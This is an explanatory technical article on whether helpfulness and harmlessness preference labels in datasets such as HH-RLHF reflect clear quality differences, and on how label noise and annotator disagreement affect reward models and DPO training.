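# Do helpfulness and harmlessness preference labels mark clear differences in quality, and what does label noise do to preference learning?

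## How the labels were collected and how models learn from them

Preference learning is a late stage in training a chat model, when a model that can already write fluent text learns which answers people like better. It learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected, usually by a person. Anthropic's HH-RLHF is among the most widely used public collections of these pairs and has a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part ("HH" stands for helpful and harmless, "RLHF" for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and counted over 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it.

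In one pair from the dataset, a user has asked what skills a receptionist needs and now wants to know the single most important one. The chosen answer names organisation and attention to detail, then adds that friendliness and customer service matter too. The rejected answer first says that it depends on the job, then names the same two skills and adds that receptionists should be attentive to customers. The chosen answer names specific skills sooner, but another worker could easily have preferred the rejected one.

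Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) print this pair in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, along with others that read very differently. In one, a user asks how to make twice-baked potatoes. The chosen answer gives a rough method, and the rejected answer asks what a twice-baked potato is. Few people would dispute that label. In another, a user wants to ruin a piano and asks for heavy things to put inside it. The chosen answer is close to nonsense (it suggests calling the thing a "dumpster fire piano"), while the rejected one asks how heavy and warns about injury. That label looks like a mistake, though if the worker was judging harmfulness, the rejected answer's offer to make suggestions might count against it.

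A label in the dataset has the same form whether it records a clear difference, a close call or a mistake. The way Anthropic collected the labels helps show which of these a given label records and how common each is.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, the interface showed two answers, from either the same model or two different ones. The worker picked one and the conversation continued from there, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

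Workers on the helpfulness task asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* answer. The answer labelled "chosen" in a harmlessness pair is therefore the one the worker did not pick.

Anthropic chose this arrangement so that red-teamers could push a model as far as it would go. As a result, harmlessness conversations got worse turn by turn, and later comparisons were often between two bad answers. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers marked as the harmless choice. They found 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer properly, and 43.7% were harmful. The labels can still be right, since a harmful answer can be the less harmful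 of two, but "chosen" often means "less bad". The audit also found that the two answers often convey the same thing. The audit's categories are judgement calls too. When its annotators re-read 400 conversations, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

In early trials, Anthropic gave red-teamers the reverse task of picking the *least* harmful answer while they were still trying to provoke harm. Bai and colleagues report that this confused some workers and often led to data collection errors. Such confusion can flip a label no matter how much the two answers differ.

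Anthropic did not strictly define "helpful" or "harmful" for its workers. It let them use their own intuitions, hoping that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. In the helpfulness instructions, it warned workers that the model invents facts, statistics and web links, and told them not to reward it for this. Even so, workers often preferred answers with links that did not work. Looking for disagreement between workers can miss this kind of error, because two workers who both skip checking the links can prefer the same bad answer.

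Anthropic selected workers by their writing rather than by the quality of their labels. It guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well, and writing was easier to spot-check. It looked at the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated. The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' and found that they agreed only about 63% of the time.

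The more common method is for researchers to label a small "golden" set carefully and score every worker against it. Bai and colleagues found this hard to apply to open-ended conversation. They tried having workers review each other's comparisons, but workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Filtering by agreement would therefore have removed some careful workers who asked hard questions, along with some careless ones.

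The interface also recorded how strongly the worker preferred an answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, so workers always had to favor one answer. The helpfulness instructions told them to press a button near the middle when two answers were about equally good or bad. Anthropic then left out every comparison with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, keeping only which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

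This removed many pairs that the worker found close. It could not remove pairs on which the worker felt sure but another worker would have felt equally sure of the opposite. In the remaining pairs, a mild preference is recorded the same way as an overwhelming one.

Anthropic collected the data in three tranches as it gave the workers better models to work with. The last column gives the pairwise accuracy of Anthropic's final reward model, the share of held-out pairs on which it scored the chosen answer higher.

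| Tranche | What produced the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early assistant model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The early model, with a reward model selecting among several samples (most often 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | Models trained by reinforcement learning on earlier labels, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none | 67% |

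Bai and colleagues thought accuracy fell because better answers are harder to tell apart, which seems at least partly right. They also thought that the quality of their workers had probably improved over the project, which should have raised accuracy. Still, we can't tell from the drop from 74% to 67% whether the extra errors are on pairs where people would disagree or on pairs that the reward model isn't good enough to judge.

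Some workers could edit an answer, and Anthropic then stored the edited version as better than the original without asking anyone to compare them. These pairs make up less than 10% of the online tranche.

Chehbouni and colleagues count 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs in the full public version. About 73% of them belong to the helpfulness part.

### From choices to scores

To learn from such labels, a model needs some assumption about how choices relate to quality. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

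$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a person prefers $y_1$. The function $r^*$ gives an answer's true score, which nobody observes directly. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change this probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

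| True score gap | People who prefer the better-scored answer | Single labels that go against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% |

A reward model is a network that learns to estimate these scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its usual training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

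Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"). The difference inside the brackets is the margin, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The loss on a pair is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at a margin of −2.

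For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.12 at margin 2 and 0.88 at margin −2. The gradient is therefore largest for pairs that the reward model currently ranks opposite to the label, whether or not the label is correct.

Some evidence suggests that the logistic curve suits this data. Bai and colleagues grouped held-out pairs of answers by the score gap their reward model predicted, then checked how often workers had preferred the higher-scored answer. For models trained only on helpfulness data, the frequencies followed the curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. Because the check averages over many pairs with the same predicted gap, it cannot show that the prediction is right for any one pair.

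### Training the chat model directly

A reward model only scores answers. In the original recipe a second step changes the chat model itself, by using reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The chat model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models differ, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

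Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best possible model for this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, it takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the score. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

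$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between scores, so it cancels. With the chat model in training in place of the ideal one, what remains of an answer's score is $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$. Putting this into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, again an average over the preference pairs:

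$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In direct preference optimization, the chat model also serves as the reward model. Its score for an answer is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the method's appeal to simpler implementation and more stable training.

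At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so every pair has a margin of exactly 0. Chehbouni and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ when they trained models on HH-RLHF. With that setting, a margin of 0.5 requires the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's to grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. Small changes per token can produce this growth because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens (words or pieces of words). Chosen answers in HH-RLHF average about 73 tokens, so raising each token's probability by about 7% would be enough.

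A DPO margin measures change from the reference model, so a pair can have a clearly positive margin while the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

### Mislabelled pairs and ambiguous pairs

People use "label noise" for both mislabelled and ambiguous pairs. A mislabelled pair has a label that goes against what nearly all careful judges would choose, for example because the worker misread the task, clicked the wrong button or trusted a dead link. An ambiguous pair is one on which careful judges disagree, because the answers are close or the judges apply different standards.

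Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers have a true score gap of 0.5, 62% of people prefer the higher-scored one. If 100 workers each label one such pair, about 38 will choose the lower-scored answer. Those 38 labels accurately report what the workers preferred, so calling them errors would be misleading.

If each pair had many labels, this disagreement would be useful, because the model could learn from it that the answers are close. For example, if 62% of the labels on a pair favour one answer, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the model's score gap is 0.5, which is the correct value.

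HH-RLHF has one label per pair. Chen and colleagues point out that one person's vote should not be confused with a unanimous preference, and that estimating the true preference takes more samples. But the loss on a pair with one label, taken alone, keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it would if everyone agreed. Other pairs, some with opposite labels on similar answers, limit the margin, and so does stopping training early. Bai and colleagues typically went through the data only once.

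A single vote cannot show whether a label favors the worse answer because the two answers are close in quality or because the label was reversed. Suppose that in one dataset, every pair has a gap of 0.5 and every worker reports honestly. In another, every pair has a gap of 4, so 98% of careful judges agree, but the collection process reverses 37% of the labels at random. The probability of such a reversal is called the flip rate and written ε, so here ε = 0.37. In both datasets, about 38% of the recorded labels go against the better-scored answer. Even someone who knew which answer was better in every pair could not tell the datasets apart by counting labels.

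New votes would quickly distinguish the dataset of clear pairs from the dataset of close pairs. If five new careful judges voted independently on each pair, all five would agree on about 91% of the clear pairs and about 10% of the close ones.

A 62–38 split in repeated votes can arise because everyone finds the answers nearly equal, or because 62% of people strongly want a direct answer and 38% strongly want a cautious one. Bradley–Terry assigns the two answers the same score gap of 0.5 in both cases. Anthropic's rule of dropping the weakest preferences reduces the number of near-equal pairs but does little about conflicting standards, so more of the ambiguity left in HH-RLHF may come from those conflicts. Lambert lists it as an open question whether disagreement among labellers is noise or signal.

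### Three views of the hard pairs

Every training run on this data leaves a hard-to-learn tail of pairs that the model fits last or never. There are three views of what this tail contains.

On the mislabelling view, most of these pairs have labels that nearly all careful judges would reverse. On the ambiguity view, most of them have no single better answer, and a different worker might well have chosen the other one. On the model-centred view, which draws on Chen and colleagues, a pair is hard mainly because of the model being trained, and its label may be correct. For instance, the reference model may give the rejected answer a much higher probability than the chosen one (a large reference log-ratio).

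All three can be true of some pairs, so the dispute is about proportions, which experiments can address. Fresh judges can label the hard pairs again to show whether they reverse the original labels, split, or confirm them. Researchers can also test whether the same pairs are hard for a different model, as they largely should be if the difficulty comes from the data. A third test is to flip the labels of the hardest pairs and train on the result. This should improve the model if most of those labels are wrong, make little difference if they are close to random, and harm the model if they are correct.

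The pairs that a model learns right away may also have wrong labels. If workers regularly prefer confident answers with invented links, a model can learn that preference as easily as any other pattern.

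## The view that hard pairs are mostly wrongly labelled

Suppose workers compare thousands of similar pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and one label in ten is a mistake. A reward model that treats these pairs alike minimises its loss by giving the better answer a 90% chance of winning, which requires a score gap of about 2.2. The correctly labelled pairs then have a margin of 2.2 and the mislabelled ones a margin of −2.2. The model can fit the mistakes only by memorising them one at a time, and a single pass through the data gives it little opportunity to do that. So if most labels in HH-RLHF are right and the mistakes are scattered, the pairs that still have negative margins after training should mostly be the mislabelled ones.

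Scattered labelling mistakes seem to leave the main pattern in place. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. The average margin halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. These swaps were in addition to any mistakes already in the original labels.

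### Scoring each label with ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used this idea to sort the labels in HH-RLHF. They started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and set aside 10% of about 170,000 comparisons as a validation set. On the rest they trained ten reward models, using the same pairs in a different random order each time. Then they computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins for each pair:

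$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

Each model $m$ gives pair $i$ a margin $d_{i,m}$. The mean of these margins over the $M = 10$ models is called the pair's "preference strength."

The mean was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, so the ten models on average ranked these pairs opposite to their labels, even after training on those labels. Training length matters because accuracy on the training and validation pairs rose together during the first pass through the data, but on later passes only the training accuracy kept rising, as it would if the models were memorising individual labels.

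The standard deviation across the ten models was largest for pairs with very low or very high means. The models share a starting point and a dataset, so their scores are not independent. A small standard deviation shows only that a pair's score does not depend much on the order of training.

Wang and colleagues print three pairs to show what the scores pick out:

| User's request | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Their class |
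|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of sensible study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 | Incorrect |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | A question about which type of running the user likes | A question about which type of program the user wants | 0.0027 | 0.22 | Ambiguous |
| A singer's home address | A refusal, calling it illegal and unethical | An address, with a warning that it may be out of date | 9.16 | 0.99 | Strong |

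Under the Bradley–Terry model, the studying pair's margin of −5.86 means that about 0.3% of people would prefer the chosen answer, so the label is almost certainly a mistake. Both replies in the running pair are clarifying questions, and either label would have been reasonable. The studying pair is an extreme case, but a substantial number of the means lie close to zero, so many pairs in the bottom quarter are probably more like the running pair.

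To check whether low mean margins mark labelling mistakes, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set, then sorted the pairs by mean margin into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original worker on 95.6% of the pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the lowest. For comparison, *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) found that the older GPT-3.5 agreed with HH-RLHF labels 63% of the time.

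The 16.4% agreement rate is the best single figure in support of the mislabelling view. GPT-4 disagreed with 418 of the 500 labels in the lowest group, but it should have matched about half of them if the pairs had been near-ties with arbitrary labels.

But 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set, and the view has to hold for the whole quarter of pairs with negative means. Within that quarter, GPT-4's agreement with the labels rises from 16% for the lowest means to about 54% for those near zero. If agreement averaged 35%, GPT-4 would disagree with about two thirds of the quarter's labels, or 16% of all labels. This rough estimate is probably too high, because many of the means lie near zero, where agreement is higher.

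### Training on each tenth of the data

Wang and colleagues also divided the training set into ten equal parts by mean margin, trained a reward model from scratch on each part, and measured each model's pairwise accuracy on the validation set.

| Part of the training set, from the lowest mean margin | Accuracy of a model trained only on that part | Their class |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than chance | Incorrect |
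| 20–40% | About chance | Ambiguous |
| Remaining 60% | Well above chance (though the top tenth was not the best) | Normal |

Training on randomly labelled pairs would leave a model at chance. To fall below chance, it must learn from labels that are consistently wrong, at least as judged by the validation labels. Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth should therefore make those pairs useful. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the work, that models trained on the flipped pairs did about as well as models trained on normal ones.

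Flipping also helped when they trained on the whole dataset. An ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps, close to one pass through the data, and then declined. When they flipped the lowest tenth of the labels, accuracy rose faster and stayed steady.

Flipping the labels also affected the chat models that Wang and colleagues then trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4-turbo compared them with models trained on the original labels, using 100 prompts each for harmlessness and helpfulness. On harmlessness, the models trained on flipped labels won 66 comparisons, tied 24 and lost 10. On helpfulness, they won 20, tied 60 and lost 20.

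Wang and colleagues suggest the labels on harmful prompts may be noisier. This is plausible because a worker who forgot that the task was to pick the more harmful answer would reverse the label. The same could happen if GPT-4's standard of harm differed from that of some workers.

Even at face value, these results do not show that most hard pairs are mislabelled. Wang and colleagues class half of the hardest 40% of the data as incorrect and the other half as ambiguous. They also claim less than the name "incorrect" suggests, and say only that they consider most labels in the lowest tenth to be wrong.

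### Whether a negative margin means a wrong label

The main objection is that the scores come from models trained on the same labels the scores are supposed to check. A label with a negative margin differs from the majority pattern but may still be correct.

The main results from the lowest fifth could appear even if no worker had made a mistake. Suppose every pair has a long answer and a short one, and three quarters of the workers honestly prefer the long answer while the rest prefer the short one. Ten reward models trained on this data would all learn to favour long answers, and would give negative margins to the 25% of labels that favour short ones. A new model trained only on that 25% would learn to favour short answers and would get 25% of the validation set right. If those labels were flipped before training, it would get 75% right.

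If the ensemble ranks 25% of the training pairs against their labels, its accuracy on those pairs is 75%. Anthropic's reward model reached between 67% and 74% on held-out pairs. Calling these disagreements with the labels noise assumes that the models are right wherever they and the workers differ.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for deciding which pairs people should label, gives two reasons why a pair can have a low or negative margin. The reward model may find no strong feature that separates the answers, or the features that favour the chosen answer may conflict with stronger ones learned from the rest of the data. A wrong label can produce such a conflict, but so can a correct label on an unusual pair, such as one where the shorter answer is better.

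A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that at least some low-margin labels follow a pattern of their own. On the validation set with its original labels, the ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the ones trained on flipped labels. They attribute this to fitting noise, but a model can't learn to predict random mistakes on pairs it has never seen. If the low-margin labels help to predict held-out labels, some of them must reflect something that recurs across the dataset, perhaps a habit or standard that a minority of workers share. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 relabelled the validation set, so GPT-4 evidently does not share that standard.

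The GPT-4 check is the natural reply to the objection, since GPT-4's labels did not come from the ten reward models. In the imaginary dataset, GPT-4 would reverse the labels favouring short answers only if it also preferred long ones. The check therefore works only to the extent that GPT-4's preferences are independent of the ensemble's.

Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, told GPT-4 to ignore their length, and compared its choices with human ones. GPT-4 agreed with people 91% of the time, and people agreed with each other 93% of the time. However, they measured this agreement on the outputs of their trained chat models rather than on pairs from HH-RLHF. Those outputs were probably much easier to compare, since Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its workers on only about 63% of the HH-RLHF pairs.

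Reward models and AI judges also appear to share biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested both and found that they preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose answers 60.1% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, noise made the bias towards length worse, and the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were swapped. In the studying example, the better answer is also far longer, so a judge would reverse the label whether it recognised the better answer or simply preferred the longer one.

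Two other checks depend less on GPT-4. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) searched HH-RLHF for labels that favoured an answer because it was long or flattering, using influence functions, which estimate how each training pair affects a model's results on a small trusted set. People then judged the 100 most suspicious pairs again without seeing the original labels. The paper concludes that such biased labels are not uncommon. This supports the claim that the dataset contains wrong labels, but a reward model that favours long answers would easily fit many of them, so they may not be among the hard pairs.

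Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared ways of cleaning preference data. One used a committee of six public reward models, chosen partly because they had not been trained on the target datasets, which avoids the direct circularity of judging labels with models that learned from them. When they flipped the HH-RLHF labels that most of the committee opposed, the average reward of the resulting chat model rose from 6.00 to 7.01, whereas flipping the lowest-margin pairs with a version of the ensemble method lowered it to 5.25. So outside models can find labels worth reversing, but a low margin from models trained on HH-RLHF itself is a less reliable guide. A separate reward model supplied the scores, and it may share some of the committee's biases.

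Together, these checks make it likely that most labels are wrong in the lowest-ranked few percent of pairs, where GPT-4 reversed five labels out of six. The evidence for wrong labels is much weaker in the rest of the bottom quarter. Yeh and Li note that preference data has no ground truth, so nobody can say how many of the flagged labels were correct.

### Repeating the measurement with newer models

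The numbers from Wang and colleagues date from January 2024 and rely on Llama 2 and the GPT-4 of that time, both now old models. A year later, Xu and colleagues repeated the first step with a single reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. It also scored the rejected response above the chosen one in 25% of the HH-RLHF pairs, and flipping those labels improved a model trained with DPO. The share is therefore not specific to Llama 2 or to the use of ten models. However, it is not very surprising that two reward models of similar size disagree with a similar share of labels on the same data, whether or not the labels are wrong.

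Xu and colleagues then used the flipped labels as ground truth in their other experiments. Measured against those labels, the baseline that relied on labels from GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, was 74.7% accurate. If flipping had removed most of the errors and left mainly clear preferences, a capable judge would probably have scored higher.

Other estimates vary more. On OpenAI's dataset of preferences between summaries, Wang and colleagues found that about 15% of pairs had negative means, while Xu and colleagues found 20%. For HH-RLHF, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives an estimated noise ratio of 38.97%, well above the 25% from the ensemble. Differences this large suggest that the figures depend heavily on the model and method used, and that none is a direct count of wrong labels.

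The mislabelling view relies most on the 16.4% agreement in the lowest-margin group, which comes from one version of GPT-4 and an ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Yeh and Li had a newer judge relabel the lowest-margin pairs group by group.

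## The view that many pairs have no single better answer

When GPT-4 reverses a worker's label, each answer has one vote. According to the ambiguity view, people would still split on many of the hard pairs no matter how many judged them.

A divided vote, such as 62–38, can arise in two ways. Either 62% of people always prefer the first answer and 38% always prefer the second, or nobody has a settled preference and each person picks the first answer 62% of the time. Asking the same people again a week later would separate the two cases, because everyone would repeat their choice in the first case but only 53% would in the second (0.62² + 0.38²).

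The remedy also depends on why the votes disagree. If people consistently want different things, their votes are good data, and a developer can collect more of them or train a model that represents both groups. If individuals have no settled preference, more votes add little, and the developer should drop the pair or ask a better question. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators, similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

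### What people disagree about

HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Diverging Preferences* (2025) used two newer datasets with several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two answers' scores served as the preference.

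Zhang and colleagues called a pair "diverging" if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless they all reported only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator found the first answer significantly better and at least one other found the second significantly better.

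To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | What the annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
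| Style | Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is nicer | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a doubtful task | 4% | 4% |
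| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to help or decline | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer | Whether the mistake is noticed, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

One user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. A labeler could prefer either answer without making a mistake.

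Only the last row of the table resembles mislabelling, such as when a worker trusts a made-up link. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error.

However, their list of causes doesn't include carelessness. The researchers inferred each cause from the two answers, so they could have mistaken a misclick on a long answer and a short one for a disagreement about length. Fairly rare mistakes can also produce many split votes. If every pair had a clearly better answer and each of four annotators independently erred one time in ten, 34% of pairs would still have at least one dissenting vote.

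Annotator error is unlikely to explain most of the splits, because overall agreement is so low. If annotators made an error on one vote in ten and otherwise agreed, Cohen's kappa would be around 0.64. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Errors alone would have to affect roughly one vote in four or five to bring agreement that low.

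### How reward models score the split pairs

A reward model that captured these disagreements would give a smaller score gap to pairs that split annotators than to pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. Pairs with strongly opposed annotators got a smaller gap than pairs without them 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, while guessing would give 50%. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority choice made little difference, although models designed to predict a spread of opinion did somewhat better.

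The gap did tend to be smaller on ties. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave the answer it rated higher a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 66% where most annotators called a tie. So a small gap is some evidence that people find two answers about equally good, but a large gap doesn't show that people agree on which is better.

This disagreement matters for the hard pairs in HH-RLHF. On a diverging pair in MultiPref, between a quarter and a half of the votes that name a winner go to the less popular answer (or to each answer, if the vote is tied). Since 39% of pairs diverge, if MultiPref had kept one randomly chosen vote per pair, roughly 10–20% of all labels would differ from the choices of a model that had learned the more popular answer, even if no annotator had made a mistake.

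This much disagreement could explain a large part of the quarter of HH-RLHF pairs with negative mean margins, though the two datasets have different answers and annotators.

It also weakens the GPT-4 check in the previous section. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the MultiPref pairs, it picked a winner on 74% of the pairs where annotators diverged and 73% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57% and 65%. GPT-4's reversal of five out of six labels in the lowest-margin group is strong evidence that GPT-4 prefers the other answer, but people could still be split on some of those pairs. Finding out would take several human votes on each pair.

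### Crowdworkers and experts on the same pairs

MultiPref's four annotators were two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used this split to ask how much the labels depend on whom a developer hires.

On 2,885 of the 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and the experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

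The 2,885 pairs are probably easier than average, since the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all items. Including the other pairs requires a rule for assigning a group's label when its two members disagree. Depending on the rule, the groups pick opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of the whole dataset.

Experts and crowdworkers can pick opposite winners even if they have the same standards. If all four annotators chose by coin toss, the two groups would pick opposite winners in half the cases where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. Coin tosses on about 18% of the 2,885 pairs would therefore be enough to produce the 9.2% rate of opposite winners. Comparing this rate with the results of random divisions of the same four annotators would help show how much of it depends on expertise.

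Jha also found that the groups disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were closely matched. The groups' labels differed on 48% of items when the models were closest in quality, 50% in the middle third and 51% when they were furthest apart. (These shares are well above 23.6% because they also cover items on which a group's own members disagreed.) This is weak evidence against the idea that people disagree only on close calls, because a much better model can still give an answer about as good as the weaker model's.

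Even so, the crowdworkers and the experts ranked the six models in MultiPref identically. Individual disagreements largely cancel when a ranking averages over thousands of votes. But changing the group of annotators moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. When Jha resampled the items, at least one model changed position 28% of the time. If more models were spread evenly over the same range, the estimated chance of a change would be 86% for ten models and above 99.9% for twenty.

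Jha expects reward models to be more vulnerable than rankings because they train on individual labels. This is plausible, but a reward model also averages over similar pairs, and Jha did not train one. All three AI judges tested in the study agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Using such a judge to correct labels would therefore tend to favour the crowdworkers' choices.

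### Choices without a settled preference

None of these comparisons shows whether an annotator who disagreed with the others would disagree again if asked again. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine people's votes. They take three categories from survey research and psychology.

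A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on many policy issues, many people's answers had almost no correlation with their answers to the same question months later.

A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. It can change with the wording of the options. For example, people choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when they hear that 10% die.

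A *measurement artefact* comes from the task itself. A rater may misunderstand the scale, or raters may take "helpful" to mean different things, such as informative, comforting or practical. Asking the same raters again won't reveal these differences, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent answers.

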